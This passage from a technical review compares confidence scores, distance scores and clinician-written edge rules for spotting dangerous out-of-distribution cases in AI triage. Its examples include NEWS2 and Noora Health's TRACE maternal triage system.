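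In their illustration, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC for telling the two groups apart is 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar inputs far below 0 flags only high values, and its AUROC is 0.92. The perfect model scores lower because it also flags low values, which are almost never unfamiliar in this example.

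### One extreme value among a hundred

Suppose a clinic describes each patient with 100 independent features, each standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The covariance matrix then has no effect, so the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average is the sum of the 100 squared values. Each squared value averages 1, so the expected total is 100. If the values follow a normal distribution, the 95th percentile of the total is about 124.

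Suppose a patient has one value 4 standard deviations from the average and is otherwise ordinary. A value that extreme occurs about once in 16,000 measurements, but it raises the expected squared distance by only 15, to 99 + 4² = 115, which is below the threshold. That increase is close to the standard deviation of the other 99 features' combined contribution, which is about 14. About 24% of such patients would exceed the threshold and be referred, compared with 5% of routine ones.

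This dilution gets worse with more features. The last column shows how extreme a single value must be to reach the threshold if the other features contribute their average amount.

| Features | 95th percentile of squared distance | Single value needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 124.3 | 5.0 |
| 512 | 565.7 | 7.4 |

A separate limit on each feature works much better here. Limits of 4 standard deviations on all 100 features would catch every patient with a value that extreme and refer only about 0.6% of routine patients.

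### An odd pair of ordinary values

As with the asthma patient's measurements, separate limits can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose a clinic measures blood pressure in both arms. Readings in each arm average 120 mmHg with a standard deviation of 20, and the correlation between arms is 0.95. A patient has 150 in one arm and 90 in the other, so the standardised values are +1.5 and −1.5. About 13% of patients have a reading at least that far from average in a given arm, so a limit on either reading would have to be very strict to catch this patient.

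For two standardised features *a* and *b* with correlation *ρ*, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

*D²* = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²) = (2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25) / 0.0975 = 90.

The 95th percentile for two features is about 6, so the router refers the patient. A patient with 150 in both arms has a squared distance of only 2.3, because the score rises with the difference between the arms, which is normally small. A large difference can be a sign of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The router would still refer the patient if the clinic added 98 unrelated features, since the expected total would be 98 + 90 = 188, well above the threshold of 124.

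The result depends on the correlation. A simpler distance that standardises each feature but ignores correlations would give 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, which would not flag the patient.

### When the representation has lost the decisive feature

Now suppose the network averages the two readings, because the average was enough to predict its training labels. This patient's average is 120, the same as a healthy patient's. If the other features also match, *h(x)* is the same for both patients, and so is any score calculated from it, as in the earlier examples of feature collapse.

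Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a small image classifier. They trained it on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

They also estimated the best that distance scores could do with larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using examples of both, which a real detector would not have. The classifier still made errors on difficult sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible because the features overlap. That claim is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, though it would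 still need examples of the unfamiliar images to do so.

Distance scores performed much worse than even this linear classifier because most features did not help separate the two groups. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a team cannot choose the directions in advance without knowing what the next dangerous case will look like.

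The researchers' main, broader objection is that neither a distance score nor a confidence score measures whether a case comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether the case has unusual features, and a confidence score measures whether the model is unsure of the label. For example, ImageNet photographs that contain several objects come from the training distribution, but they get low confidence because more than one label is correct. Confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

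Li and colleagues found limits to several common remedies:

- Larger networks with more training data had more useful features, but even the largest one they tested left over 5% error for the linear classifier.
- Training a network to be uncertain about a set of outliers usually improved detection of new categories, but cost more than 10% in accuracy on altered versions of familiar images.
- Adding an "anything else" category worked only for inputs similar to the examples of it in training. With cups and skyscrapers as examples, a network that knew keyboards and porcupines recognised bottles as unfamiliar but not hamsters.
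- Ensembles and related methods measure uncertainty about which model is right. This uncertainty shrinks as the amount of familiar data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs are as likely as before.

These arguments apply most strongly to a danger that the training labels do not cover. If a triage model's training data include many labelled emergencies, training favours keeping the features that distinguish them.

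### Why labels matter, and when they are not enough

*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* proves a related result for networks trained without labels. These networks learn a substitute task, such as recognising that two altered images came from the same photograph.

1. Suppose an image has two independent parts, *x₁* (whose face it is) and *x₂* (the expression), and that the substitute task needs only *x₁*.
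2. Training compresses the image into a representation *z* that keeps what the task needs and nothing else.
3. Then *z* contains no information about *x₂*. In the notation of information theory, *I(x₂; z)* = 0.
4. Any label that depends only on *x₂* is therefore independent of *z*, so no score calculated from *z* can distinguish a new expression from a familiar one.

The paper calls this label blindness. Choosing different expressions for the training set does not help, because the choice also depends only on *x₂*. The strict result requires complete independence and perfect compression, and real networks are unlikely to meet either condition exactly. A weaker version uses Fano's inequality to set a lower bound on the error rate. This bound rises as the representation carries less information about the label.

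The researchers tested this by holding out a random quarter of the categories in three datasets and treating those categories as unfamiliar. The datasets contained images of facial expressions, car models and kinds of food, so the unfamiliar images closely resembled the familiar ones. The table gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

| Score | Expressions | Cars | Food |
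|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, network trained with labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Nearest neighbour, no labels | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Mahalanobis, no labels | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| CLIPN, pretrained on captioned images | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

The distance scores were close to chance on expressions and cars. The labelled network did better, but it differed in both its training and its type of score, so labels may not explain the whole difference. CLIPN did well on cars, where many captions in its training data named the make and model, and badly on expressions, where the captions had little to do with the labels. The last row gives one of three CLIPN scores, and the best of the three reached only 0.587 on expressions.

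An AUROC of 0.708 still gives a router little protection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar faces, the labelled network's confidence score also accepted 88% of the faces with an unfamiliar expression.

Even when a method has labels for all its routine cases, there is a mathematical limit on how well it can detect unfamiliar ones. As an invented example, suppose routine patients' temperatures are spread evenly between 36 and 38 °C, and half of all new patients have an unfamiliar disease. In one hospital, patients with the disease have temperatures between 37 and 38 °C, so the best rule based on temperature refers everyone above 37 °C and makes errors on 25% of all patients. In another hospital, the disease produces temperatures between 36 and 37 °C, and the same rule makes errors on 75%. The routine training data are identical in both hospitals, so a method that learns only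 from them cannot determine which rule to use. If the disease always produced temperatures above 38 °C, referring everyone outside the routine range would make no errors.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* derives a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet and proves that some settings fail it, so no method can succeed in them. Some assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. The paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in several practical settings.

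Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the existing theory is too pessimistic, since detection often works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same amount of data must be enough for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can vary by problem. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. Where learning is possible, they also provide algorithms and estimate how much data is required. In the two-hospital example, more routine data would not help under either definition, because it would still look the same in both hospitals.

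### Comparisons with plain confidence

Earlier tests gave little reason to expect large gains from more complex scores. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether a wide range of uncertainty estimates could identify out-of-distribution patients in electronic health records, which mix numbers with categories. They used realistic and clinically relevant patient groups. Almost none of the techniques gave convincing results, which partly contradicted earlier studies. Those groups may not resemble routine patients, so the test does not isolate extreme cases that look routine.

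Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared confidence scores, dropout-based uncertainty, separately trained confidence estimators and the Mahalanobis distance on several image datasets. Their test images included unseen subtypes of known categories, completely new categories, and 15 kinds of image corruption at five intensities. The top softmax probability performed best overall on their metric, selective risk averaged over all coverages.

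Jaeger and colleagues also criticise the usual evaluation of detectors, which scores them on how well they identify inputs from another dataset, whether or not the classifier gets those inputs wrong. A router that refers every image from a new hospital's scanner would do well on such a test, even if the classifier read them all correctly. Knowing whether a score finds the classifier's errors is more useful to a team deciding what to refer.

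In a small study, *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and used several scores to rank its 708 errors among 10,000 test images. The distance score measured each image's standardised distance from the average of its predicted category. The combined score used logistic regression to predict errors from the top probability, distance and entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability across the categories).

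| Score | AUROC for finding errors | Errors in the most trusted 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.923 | 8 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 34 |

Adding distance to entropy made the ranking worse, especially among the most trusted images, where a router would normally act without review. At 90% coverage the difference almost disappeared, with 281 errors for entropy and 286 for the combined score.

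The distance score also made it harder to guarantee a maximum error rate. Gogulapati used a bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's with a 5% limit on selective risk. With 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, entropy allowed coverage of 84.8% and the combined score allowed 80.6%. With 250, entropy allowed 70.8%, but neither distance alone nor the combined score could support the guarantee at any coverage.

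ShiftGuard does not settle whether distance scores are useful. Gogulapati trained only one network and tested it on ordinary images from familiar categories, where a distance score helps least. The distance he chose ignores correlations, so it would have missed the odd pair of blood pressure readings. He did not test a full Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, examined a different extra signal: whether an answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. They made six mild changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation and a slight blur. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of altered images that kept the original label, and 1 minus the average change in the top probability.

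On unaltered images, the consistency score was worse than confidence at finding errors. Across 48 runs with convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the top probability. It also took 8 to 15 times as much computation. In a separate check on answers with at least 90% confidence, the share that kept their label was no better than chance at finding errors (0.508).

Kalita and Singh show mathematically that if a change to the image moves the network's raw outputs by a total distance *Δ*, it can alter the label only if the winning category's lead was at most √2 × *Δ*. The original output already contains that lead, so consistency can add information only if the outputs move more or less for wrong answers than for right ones with the same lead. On unaltered images, they moved by almost the same amount.

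The researchers then used 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to compare the scores on unfamiliar and deliberately altered images. The unfamiliar images came from a far set of house numbers and a near set, CIFAR-100. The attacks that produced the altered images changed each pixel by at most 2 or 8 steps on a 255-step scale to make the network answer wrongly. The table gives the AUROC for separating these images from ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

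| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Attack, 2 steps | Attack, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.370 | 0.023 |
| Energy | 0.889 | 0.853 | 0.366 | 0.022 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 0.801 | 0.723 | 0.875 |
| Consistency | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.726 |

The Mahalanobis distance matched confidence on the far images and did worse on the near ones, but it was much better at detecting attacks. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.023 on attacks, which means it was almost always higher on attacked images than on ordinary ones. A distance score could be worth adding for fraud screening or content moderation, where people try to mislead the model. But an attacker who knows about the detector can adapt. When Kalita and Singh designed attacks to also keep the answer stable, the consistency score no longer detected them, though at most 9% of those attacks still changed the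 network's answer.

Consistency also helped with noisy photographs, where confidence was much too high. Its AUROC for finding errors was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than that of the winning category's lead. But combining it usefully with confidence required labelled examples of similar noise, because a combination trained on other kinds of corruption gained almost nothing.

Kalita and Singh's closest test to a rare, dangerous case used retinal scans. Drusen, deposits beneath the retina, made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen, and its wrong answers were as stable under small changes as its other answers. Adjusting the networks' outputs for the true proportions in the test set raised average recognition from 14% to 53%. A clinic whose emergencies are as rare in use as they were in training has no such mismatch to correct, so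 it would have to penalise missed emergencies more heavily in its decision rule. Kalita and Singh did not test the Mahalanobis distance on these scans.

The studies differ in how closely their unfamiliar inputs resembled routine ones.

| Study | Shifts tested | Closest to a look-alike case |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | New categories of images and text | Dogs shown to a network that knows cats |
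| *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* | Categories held out from the same dataset | New expressions on similar faces |
| Jaeger and colleagues | New subtypes, new categories, corruptions | Unseen subtypes of known categories |
| Gogulapati | None | None selected |
| Kalita and Singh | Corruptions, attacks, near and far images, changed proportions | A rare retinal condition |

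The dogs and the facial expressions count as look-alike cases because they are out of distribution but the network represents them much like familiar inputs. Distance scores did badly on both. None of these studies used test cases chosen because routine handling would cause serious harm, so their results cannot show how many emergencies a distance score would catch.

### Testing the representation with twins

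A team can adapt the linear classifier from Li and colleagues to test whether a distance score could work on its own extreme cases. The team records the model's features for each extreme case and its routine twin from the confidence test, trains a linear classifier on most of the pairs to tell extreme cases from twins, and measures the classifier's AUROC on the rest. Only the result on the held-out pairs is informative, because with 100 pairs and 512 features, a linear classifier can almost always separate its own training cases perfectly, even if the features contain nothing useful.

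The team compares this result with the AUROC of the distance score on the same held-out pairs. If the classifier reaches 0.90 and the distance score 0.55 (invented figures), the features contain information about the danger, but irrelevant variation obscures it in the distance score. The team can then use the classifier as a signal for that kind of danger, though it may not detect other kinds.

If both are near 0.5, the last layer may have lost the decisive feature while an earlier layer still contains it. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) describes several detectors that use more than one layer. One counts how many of a case's nearest neighbours in each layer support the model's answer. Another combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, but needs examples of unfamiliar or attacked inputs to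 learn how to weight those distances. Capelli and colleagues' own method compares a case's pattern across layers with the typical pattern for the predicted category, and they report better results than earlier methods on two image classifiers.

If no layer separates the pairs, the team has to calculate a signal, such as the difference in blood pressure between the two arms, directly from the original record.

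## Choosing domain features that mark an extreme case

An edge signal depends on an expert's judgement about which facts are dangerous, unlike confidence and distance scores, which depend on what a model has learned. Hospitals and chemists have long used such signals, and a maternal health service in India has published a detailed test of 231 of them.

### From a harm to a signal

The asthma patient whom ChatGPT Health told to wait a day or two can illustrate how a team builds an edge signal.

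1. Start from harms and past misses. The team lists the outcomes it most needs to prevent, such as a patient who stops breathing at home, and collects cases in which the model or a person missed the danger.
2. Ask experts which single fact would change their decision. An expert reads about the patient's routine twin, who got full relief from one use of the inhaler, and names the smallest change that would make them send the twin to hospital. One expert might choose four uses with only partial relief, and another a raised carbon dioxide reading.
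3. Check that the record contains the fact at the time of the decision. If the intake form does not ask how often the patient has used the inhaler, the team has to add the question or choose another fact.
4. Write the signal with exact limits. "The inhaler isn't helping" is open to interpretation, whereas "three or more uses in 12 hours without full relief" (an invented limit) gives the same result every time.
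5. Measure the signal's sensitivity and false alarms on cases that the team did not use to write it.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) sorts warning signs in triage conversations into categories that experts could use as a starting point. They include the need for immediate life-saving treatment, vital signs in the danger zone for the patient's age, vague symptoms such as feeling unwell without knowing where, and ways of getting injured, such as a fall from more than 20 feet. The finding in the paper's title is also a reason to check each fact separately, because a rule that looks for a later fact can compensate if the model settles on the first complaint and gives too little weight to what the patient mentions afterward.

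The last step is to test the signal on a realistic mix of cases. Suppose it catches 80 of 100 extreme cases and flags 3 of their 100 routine twins. Then 96% of its alerts are correct, but only because half the test cases are extreme. In a stream of 10,000 cases with 50 extreme ones, the same rates would give 40 correct alerts and about 299 false ones, so only 12% of alerts would be correct. Twins resemble extreme cases more than most routine cases do, so the team should also measure false alarms on a random sample of ordinary cases. It should also change irrelevant details to check that the signal still works, since ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared after one such change.

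### Five forms of edge signal

Most edge signals take one of the five forms in the table. The haemoglobin rule and all the payment rules are invented examples, and the other triage rules come from systems described below.

| Form | Triage | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Single-value limit | Temperature of 35 °C or below | Transfer above £10,000 |
| Combination | Leg swelling with chest pain after childbirth | New payee on the day of a password change |
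| Context-dependent rule | Reduced fetal movement after the first trimester | Cash withdrawals of £3,000 from a student account |
| Trend over time | Haemoglobin down by 2 g/dL in two days | Five transfers to one payee, each larger than the last |
| Missing decisive information | Confusion that may or may not be new | No record of the device used to log in |

NEWS2, a widely used hospital chart, has a rule of the simplest form, the single-value limit. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes the chart, which helps hospital and ambulance staff detect patients who are getting worse. Staff score breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature from 0 to 3 by how far each is from normal. They add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, and the total determines how urgently someone must respond.

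A total NEWS score of 5 or more requires an urgent response. A score of 3 on any one measurement also requires an urgent review, whatever the total. The table gives the temperature bands from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Temperature | Points |
|---|---|
| 35.0 °C or below | 3 |
| 35.1–36.0 °C | 1 |
| 36.1–38.0 °C | 0 |
| 38.1–39.0 °C | 1 |
| 39.1 °C or above | 2 |

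A patient at 34 °C whose other measurements are normal has a total NEWS2 score of 3. That total alone puts the patient at low risk and leaves a nurse to decide whether to do more. Under the separate rule for a single 3, the nurse must tell the medical team, and staff must check the patient at least every hour. At the same temperature, the invented model that extrapolated from body temperature was 99.995% confident that the patient had no infection. NEWS2 avoids this mistake because clinicians set a separate limit for cold patients, knowing that a low temperature in severe sepsis is as worrying as a high one. If staff suspect an infection, the single 3 also moves this patient from the low to the moderate risk group for sepsis, according to Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for clinicians.

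The first version of the chart treated a score of 3 on any one measurement as equivalent to a total of 5. An analysis of a large set of patient records found that escalating care for every such score would have increased workload by 40% compared with using a total of 5, while detecting only 3% more adverse outcomes. Serious illness usually disturbs several measurements at once, so the total already catches most of these patients. The Royal College of Physicians then revised the chart, keeping the single-value rule but attaching a less urgent response to it.

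The limit matters as much as the measurement. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020) studied an emergency department in Oslo that used single-value limits to call a resuscitation team. The temperature limit was below 32 °C, so a temperature of 34 °C would not have triggered a call.

Among 1,586 patients whom staff had already judged to be potentially critically ill, the Oslo limits flagged 497, including 79 of the 154 who died. A NEWS2 total of 5 or more caught far more of the deaths, 134, but flagged almost twice as many patients, 938. The two were about equally good at predicting which patients would need critical care in the department, with AUROCs of 0.685 for the limits and 0.687 for the NEWS2 total. The hospital used the limits to call its team, which may have influenced who received critical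 care. Engebretsen and colleagues suggest keeping the limits and adding the NEWS2 total as a second trigger.

### When one reading is not enough

The asthma patient needs a separate rule because her oxygen saturation of 93–94% scores only 1 or 2 points on NEWS2, which doesn't include peak flow or carbon dioxide. A combination rule like the one about inhaler use would refer her. Combinations also reduce false alarms. If 5% of routine patients have one symptom, 4% have another and the two are unrelated (invented figures), only 0.2% have both. But the rule then misses extreme cases in which either symptom is absent or unrecorded.

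A context-dependent rule scores the same reading differently for different patients. Some people with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide and can become dangerously ill if they receive too much oxygen. Their target saturation is 88–92%, whereas most people's is 96% or above. The first version of NEWS used a single saturation scale for everyone, so one of these patients on oxygen at a correct 90% scored 3 for the saturation and 2 for the oxygen, enough for an urgent alert. Staff could lower the score by giving more oxygen, which might harm the patient.

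NEWS2 therefore has a second oxygen scale for these patients. A saturation of 90% scores 0 on this scale, while 97% on extra oxygen scores 3 instead of the 0 it would score on the ordinary scale. The context can be wrong too, so the Royal College of Physicians allows the second scale only after a blood test has confirmed the condition and a competent clinician has recorded the decision.

Age can also change what a reading means. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, tested a version of the chart with different limits for frail older people, whose bodies react less strongly to illness. A temperature of 38.5 °C scores 3 on GEWS and 1 on NEWS. Among 511 patients with a median age of 85, 49.7% of GEWS alerts at a total of 5 or more came before a real deterioration, compared with 36.5% for NEWS. The different limits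 may not explain all of the improvement, because GEWS also includes pain and agitation and measures oxygen use in more detail.

Some dangers can be detected only by comparing a patient's current reading with earlier ones. A systolic blood pressure of 95 mmHg scores 2 on NEWS2 whether the patient has always had that pressure or had 140 the day before. The Royal College of Physicians notes that some healthy people naturally have a pressure below 100, and that earlier records can confirm this. A trend rule uses those records to distinguish the two patients. It must specify how large a change counts, over what period, and what to do when there is no earlier reading. Otherwise, the router may treat a missing reading as no change, and the rule fails for new patients, for whom the system has the least data.

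The fifth form, missing decisive information, deals with this problem by making the gap a reason for referral. NEWS2 gives 3 points for new confusion, a possible sign of sepsis, and staff who can't tell whether a patient's confusion is new must assume it is. The rule is cautious, but it depends on staff noticing the confusion. Baeyens and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 4.3% for this item, compared with 20.0% for the 4AT, a short screening test for delirium.

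A team should not rely on a language model to flag missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can decide whether a hospital has to report a safety incident to the authorities. In 257 of its cases, the correct answer is "uncertain". Ten of the models, including GPT-5, answered "reportable" in more than 65% of these cases. MedGemma 27B gave that answer in 98.4% of them and never answered "uncertain". If the team knows which fields are decisive, a few lines of code that check whether those fields are filled in would reliably refer such cases.

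### Defining where a model may act

Edge signals can also define the range of cases in which a team trusts a model. Chemists call this range the applicability domain. Their models predict properties such as toxicity from descriptors, which are numbers that describe a compound's structure or behaviour. Under OECD guidance, such a model needs a clearly defined applicability domain before regulators can rely on it.

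The simplest domain is a set of limits taken from the training data. *Explainable random forest predictions of polyester biodegradability using high-throughput biodegradation data* accepts a material only if all its features appear in the training set and it has every feature that all the training materials share. This method suits small datasets, but it flags unfamiliar materials, which may not be the dangerous ones.

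Leverage is a common alternative for models that fit a straight line or plane. It measures how far a compound lies from the average of the training compounds, using only the descriptors that the chemist chose for the model. With one descriptor *x*, the leverage is

*h* = 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²,

where *n* is the number of training compounds, *x̄* is their average and the sum is over all of them. The average leverage in the training set is (*p* + 1)/*n*, where *p* is the number of descriptors. Chemists usually set the warning limit at three times that average, 3(*p* + 1)/*n*.

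Suppose a model has 50 training compounds and one descriptor. The warning limit is 3 × 2/50 = 0.12. The sum in the formula equals 49*s*², where *s* is the standard deviation, so a compound reaches the limit when

0.02 + (*x* − *x̄*)² / (49*s*²) = 0.12, which gives |*x* − *x̄*| = √4.9 × *s* ≈ 2.2*s*.

The rule flags a compound more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the average. If the descriptor measures how readily a compound dissolves in fat, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures), the model's predictions are suspect for compounds that score below −0.2 or above 4.2.

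Leverage is the Mahalanobis distance in another form, so extra descriptors dilute it in the same way. Adding nine descriptors unrelated to the first raises the warning limit to 0.66. A compound that is average on all nine is then flagged only if its first descriptor is more than 5.6 standard deviations from the average. Expert choice reduces this dilution by keeping the list of descriptors short. It also creates the main weakness, because leverage can't detect a toxic feature that none of the chosen descriptors measures.

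A strict domain can exclude most of the cases a team hoped to automate. *Skin Doctor*, a set of models that predict whether a compound will cause a skin allergy, measured the average similarity between each new compound and its five nearest training compounds. Requiring an average of at least 0.75 raised one model's score from 0.41 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 28% of the test compounds met that limit. A limit of 0.50 excluded about 3% of compounds and barely changed the overall score, although predictions for the excluded compounds were poor, scoring 0.2 or lower. The looser limit would suit a team that wants to remove a few bad predictions without referring many cases, and the stricter limit would suit a team that can refer most of its cases.

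Automated driving has a similar concept, the operational design domain, which lists the conditions in which a system may drive, such as road types, speeds, weather and lighting. A system might be allowed to drive only on dry motorways in daylight at up to 90 km/h (an invented example). Outside those conditions, it has to hand over to the driver or stop safely. The list is useful only if the car can detect each condition, such as whether the road is wet.

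A triage team can write the same kind of list before it writes rules for any particular disease. Under NEWS2's list, staff should not use the score for children under 16 or during pregnancy, and should use it with caution for patients with spinal cord injuries. A router that refers everyone such a list excludes does not need to estimate how sick they are.

### TRACE, a system of 231 rules

Noora Health, a non-profit, supports families in India after they leave hospital, and its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. Some messages describe emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Noora Health changed the system that detects them. Originally, a language model read each message together with a flat list of danger signs and decided whether it was an emergency. The new system,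 TRACE, uses written rules to make that decision.

TRACE processes a message in three stages.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, translates the message into English. Most families write in one of six Indian languages, usually in Roman letters.
2. The same model extracts symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy. It uses a vocabulary that links 745 phrases from patients to 184 standard symptoms, so that "baby is not moving" becomes "reduced fetal movement".
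3. A program compares the symptoms, the details and the patient's stored profile with 231 rules written by clinicians, and labels the message an emergency if a rule applies.

Of the 231 rules, 141 need only one symptom, such as a seizure. The other 90 need a second symptom or a particular context. For example, burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency only with a fever, and reduced fetal movement is an emergency only after the first trimester.

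The test set contained 427 real messages that the researchers had not used to adjust the system's prompts, and 147 of them were emergencies. Two clinicians independently labelled every message. The researchers compared TRACE with the old system, with a language model that had the structured rules in its prompt and made the decision itself, and with a version of TRACE that did not infer context from the message. The table gives each system's sensitivity and 95% confidence interval. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

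| System | Emergencies caught | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with flat list | 83 | 0.565 (0.483–0.646) | 44 |
| Model with rules in prompt | 123 | 0.837 (0.776–0.891) | 87 |
| TRACE without inferred context | 119 | 0.810 (0.741–0.871) | 71 |
| TRACE | 119 | 0.810 (0.741–0.871) | 73 |

Replacing the flat list with structured rules in the prompt produced the largest gain. The rules caught 40 more emergencies but raised 43 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary alert. The rules also contain more medical knowledge than the list, so the test can't show whether the knowledge or the structure helped.

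Moving the decision from the model to a program did not measurably improve accuracy. TRACE caught four fewer emergencies than the model with rules in its prompt and raised 14 fewer false alarms. The confidence intervals overlap. TRACE also costs about 1.5 times as much per message. Its main benefit is that staff can trace every error to a stage. If the model extracted the right symptoms but no rule applied, a clinician can add or widen a rule without changing the prompt or repeating the whole evaluation.

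Inferring context from the message made no measurable difference either. This does not show that context is unimportant, because both versions of TRACE could already use the patient's stored profile, which often contains the due date or the baby's age.

TRACE went into use in June 2026 and had handled 152,421 messages by the time of the report. It flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%) as emergencies, and nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as unnecessary. On the test set, clinicians judged 38% of its flags to be wrong, about twice the share nurses marked in live use. Live messages may be easier to classify, but nurses working under time pressure may also leave some false alarms unmarked. Nurses also reported no increase in missed emergencies, which is weaker evidence than a count based on clinicians' review of a sample of unflagged messages. Jagga and colleagues plan to check how accurate the nurses'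 corrections are.

TRACE still missed 28 of the 147 test emergencies, or about a fifth. Some of these may be doubtful labels, since the two clinicians agreed on only 83% of messages and the senior one decided the rest. The rules follow Noora Health's own protocol, so another service could get different results. Nurses answer the messages that TRACE does not flag, so they may still notice an emergency later. A system that answered those messages automatically would lack this protection. The effect on patients' health will be unknown until a planned randomised trial reports.

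Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, report a larger gain from a related design for telephone triage. Their language model chooses one of the commercial guidelines nurses use, then answers the guideline's questions about the caller. Its accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.47 for a model that triaged callers directly. Over-triage was at most 0.02, while the baselines reached up to 0.50 on the same subset of cases. All five researchers work for Vstorm, a Polish company, so an independent test would be valuable. The result suggests that guidelines can reduce false alarms as well as misses, whereas Noora Health's rules increased false alarms.

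### What written rules miss

The most serious objection to rules is that they cover only the dangers someone has listed. In its development data, one of the emergencies TRACE missed came from a woman who wrote that nine months had passed and that the date of her operation had passed too. The vocabulary did not include being overdue as a symptom, so the model extracted no symptom and no rule could apply. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that a system of checks can be complete only within a defined domain. Diagnosis is open-ended, so a set of rules can be complete for the conditions it describes and still miss all others.

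*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared Britain's NHS 111 online symptom checker, which follows fixed rules, with two chatbots, ChatGPT running GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Brown wrote ten patient descriptions, five of them emergencies. One patient had acute angle closure glaucoma, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye that can cause blindness. The symptom checker asked eight questions and recommended a call with a nurse, while both chatbots sent the patient to the emergency department.

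Both chatbots were also too cautious in one case, sending a patient with a kidney infection to the emergency department although the guidelines allowed a family doctor to treat it. The symptom checker got this case right, so each of the three systems was right on nine of the ten cases. Brown wrote and labelled all the cases herself and ran each one once per system, so the test can show that a rule-based checker may miss a danger that a language model recognises, but not how often. In a selective system, the nurse's call would count as a referral, so the patient in the case the checker missed would still have been reviewed, but the review might have come too late.

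Rules can also miss a listed danger when a language model supplies the facts, because every stage before the rule has to work. Suppose translation preserves the decisive fact in 98% of emergencies, extraction finds it in 95% of those, and the rules cover 90% of what extraction finds (invented figures). The whole system then catches about 84% of emergencies (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90). Extraction errors can also cause false alarms. A pregnant woman asked TRACE what to do if there was swelling on her baby's lungs, and the model recorded that she herself had difficulty breathing.

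False alarms build up as a team adds rules. Fifty rules that each flag one routine case in 200, independently of one another, would together refer 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%, of routine cases. Teams tend to add a rule after every miss and seldom remove one, so they should regularly count the extreme cases that only that rule catches, for each rule. A rule with a count of zero is a candidate for removal, unless the danger it targets is too rare for the count to be informative.

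Experts need to keep updating the rules. Noora Health's clinicians added 48 rules after TRACE went into use, about a fifth of the original number. Some existing rules also needed changes. TRACE missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the relevant rule applied only to patients enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, and she was enrolled in a general programme. Another rule was too broad because it treated any prolonged bleeding after childbirth as an emergency. The oxygen scale in the first version of NEWS was a more serious problem, because following it could itself harm a patient. User feedback led to a correction five years after the chart's launch.

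Finally, an accurate signal may not improve outcomes, because it helps only if someone responds in time and can do something useful. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* cites a 2021 Cochrane review, which found that early-warning scores and rapid response teams may make little or no difference to deaths in hospital.

### Rules compared with confidence thresholds
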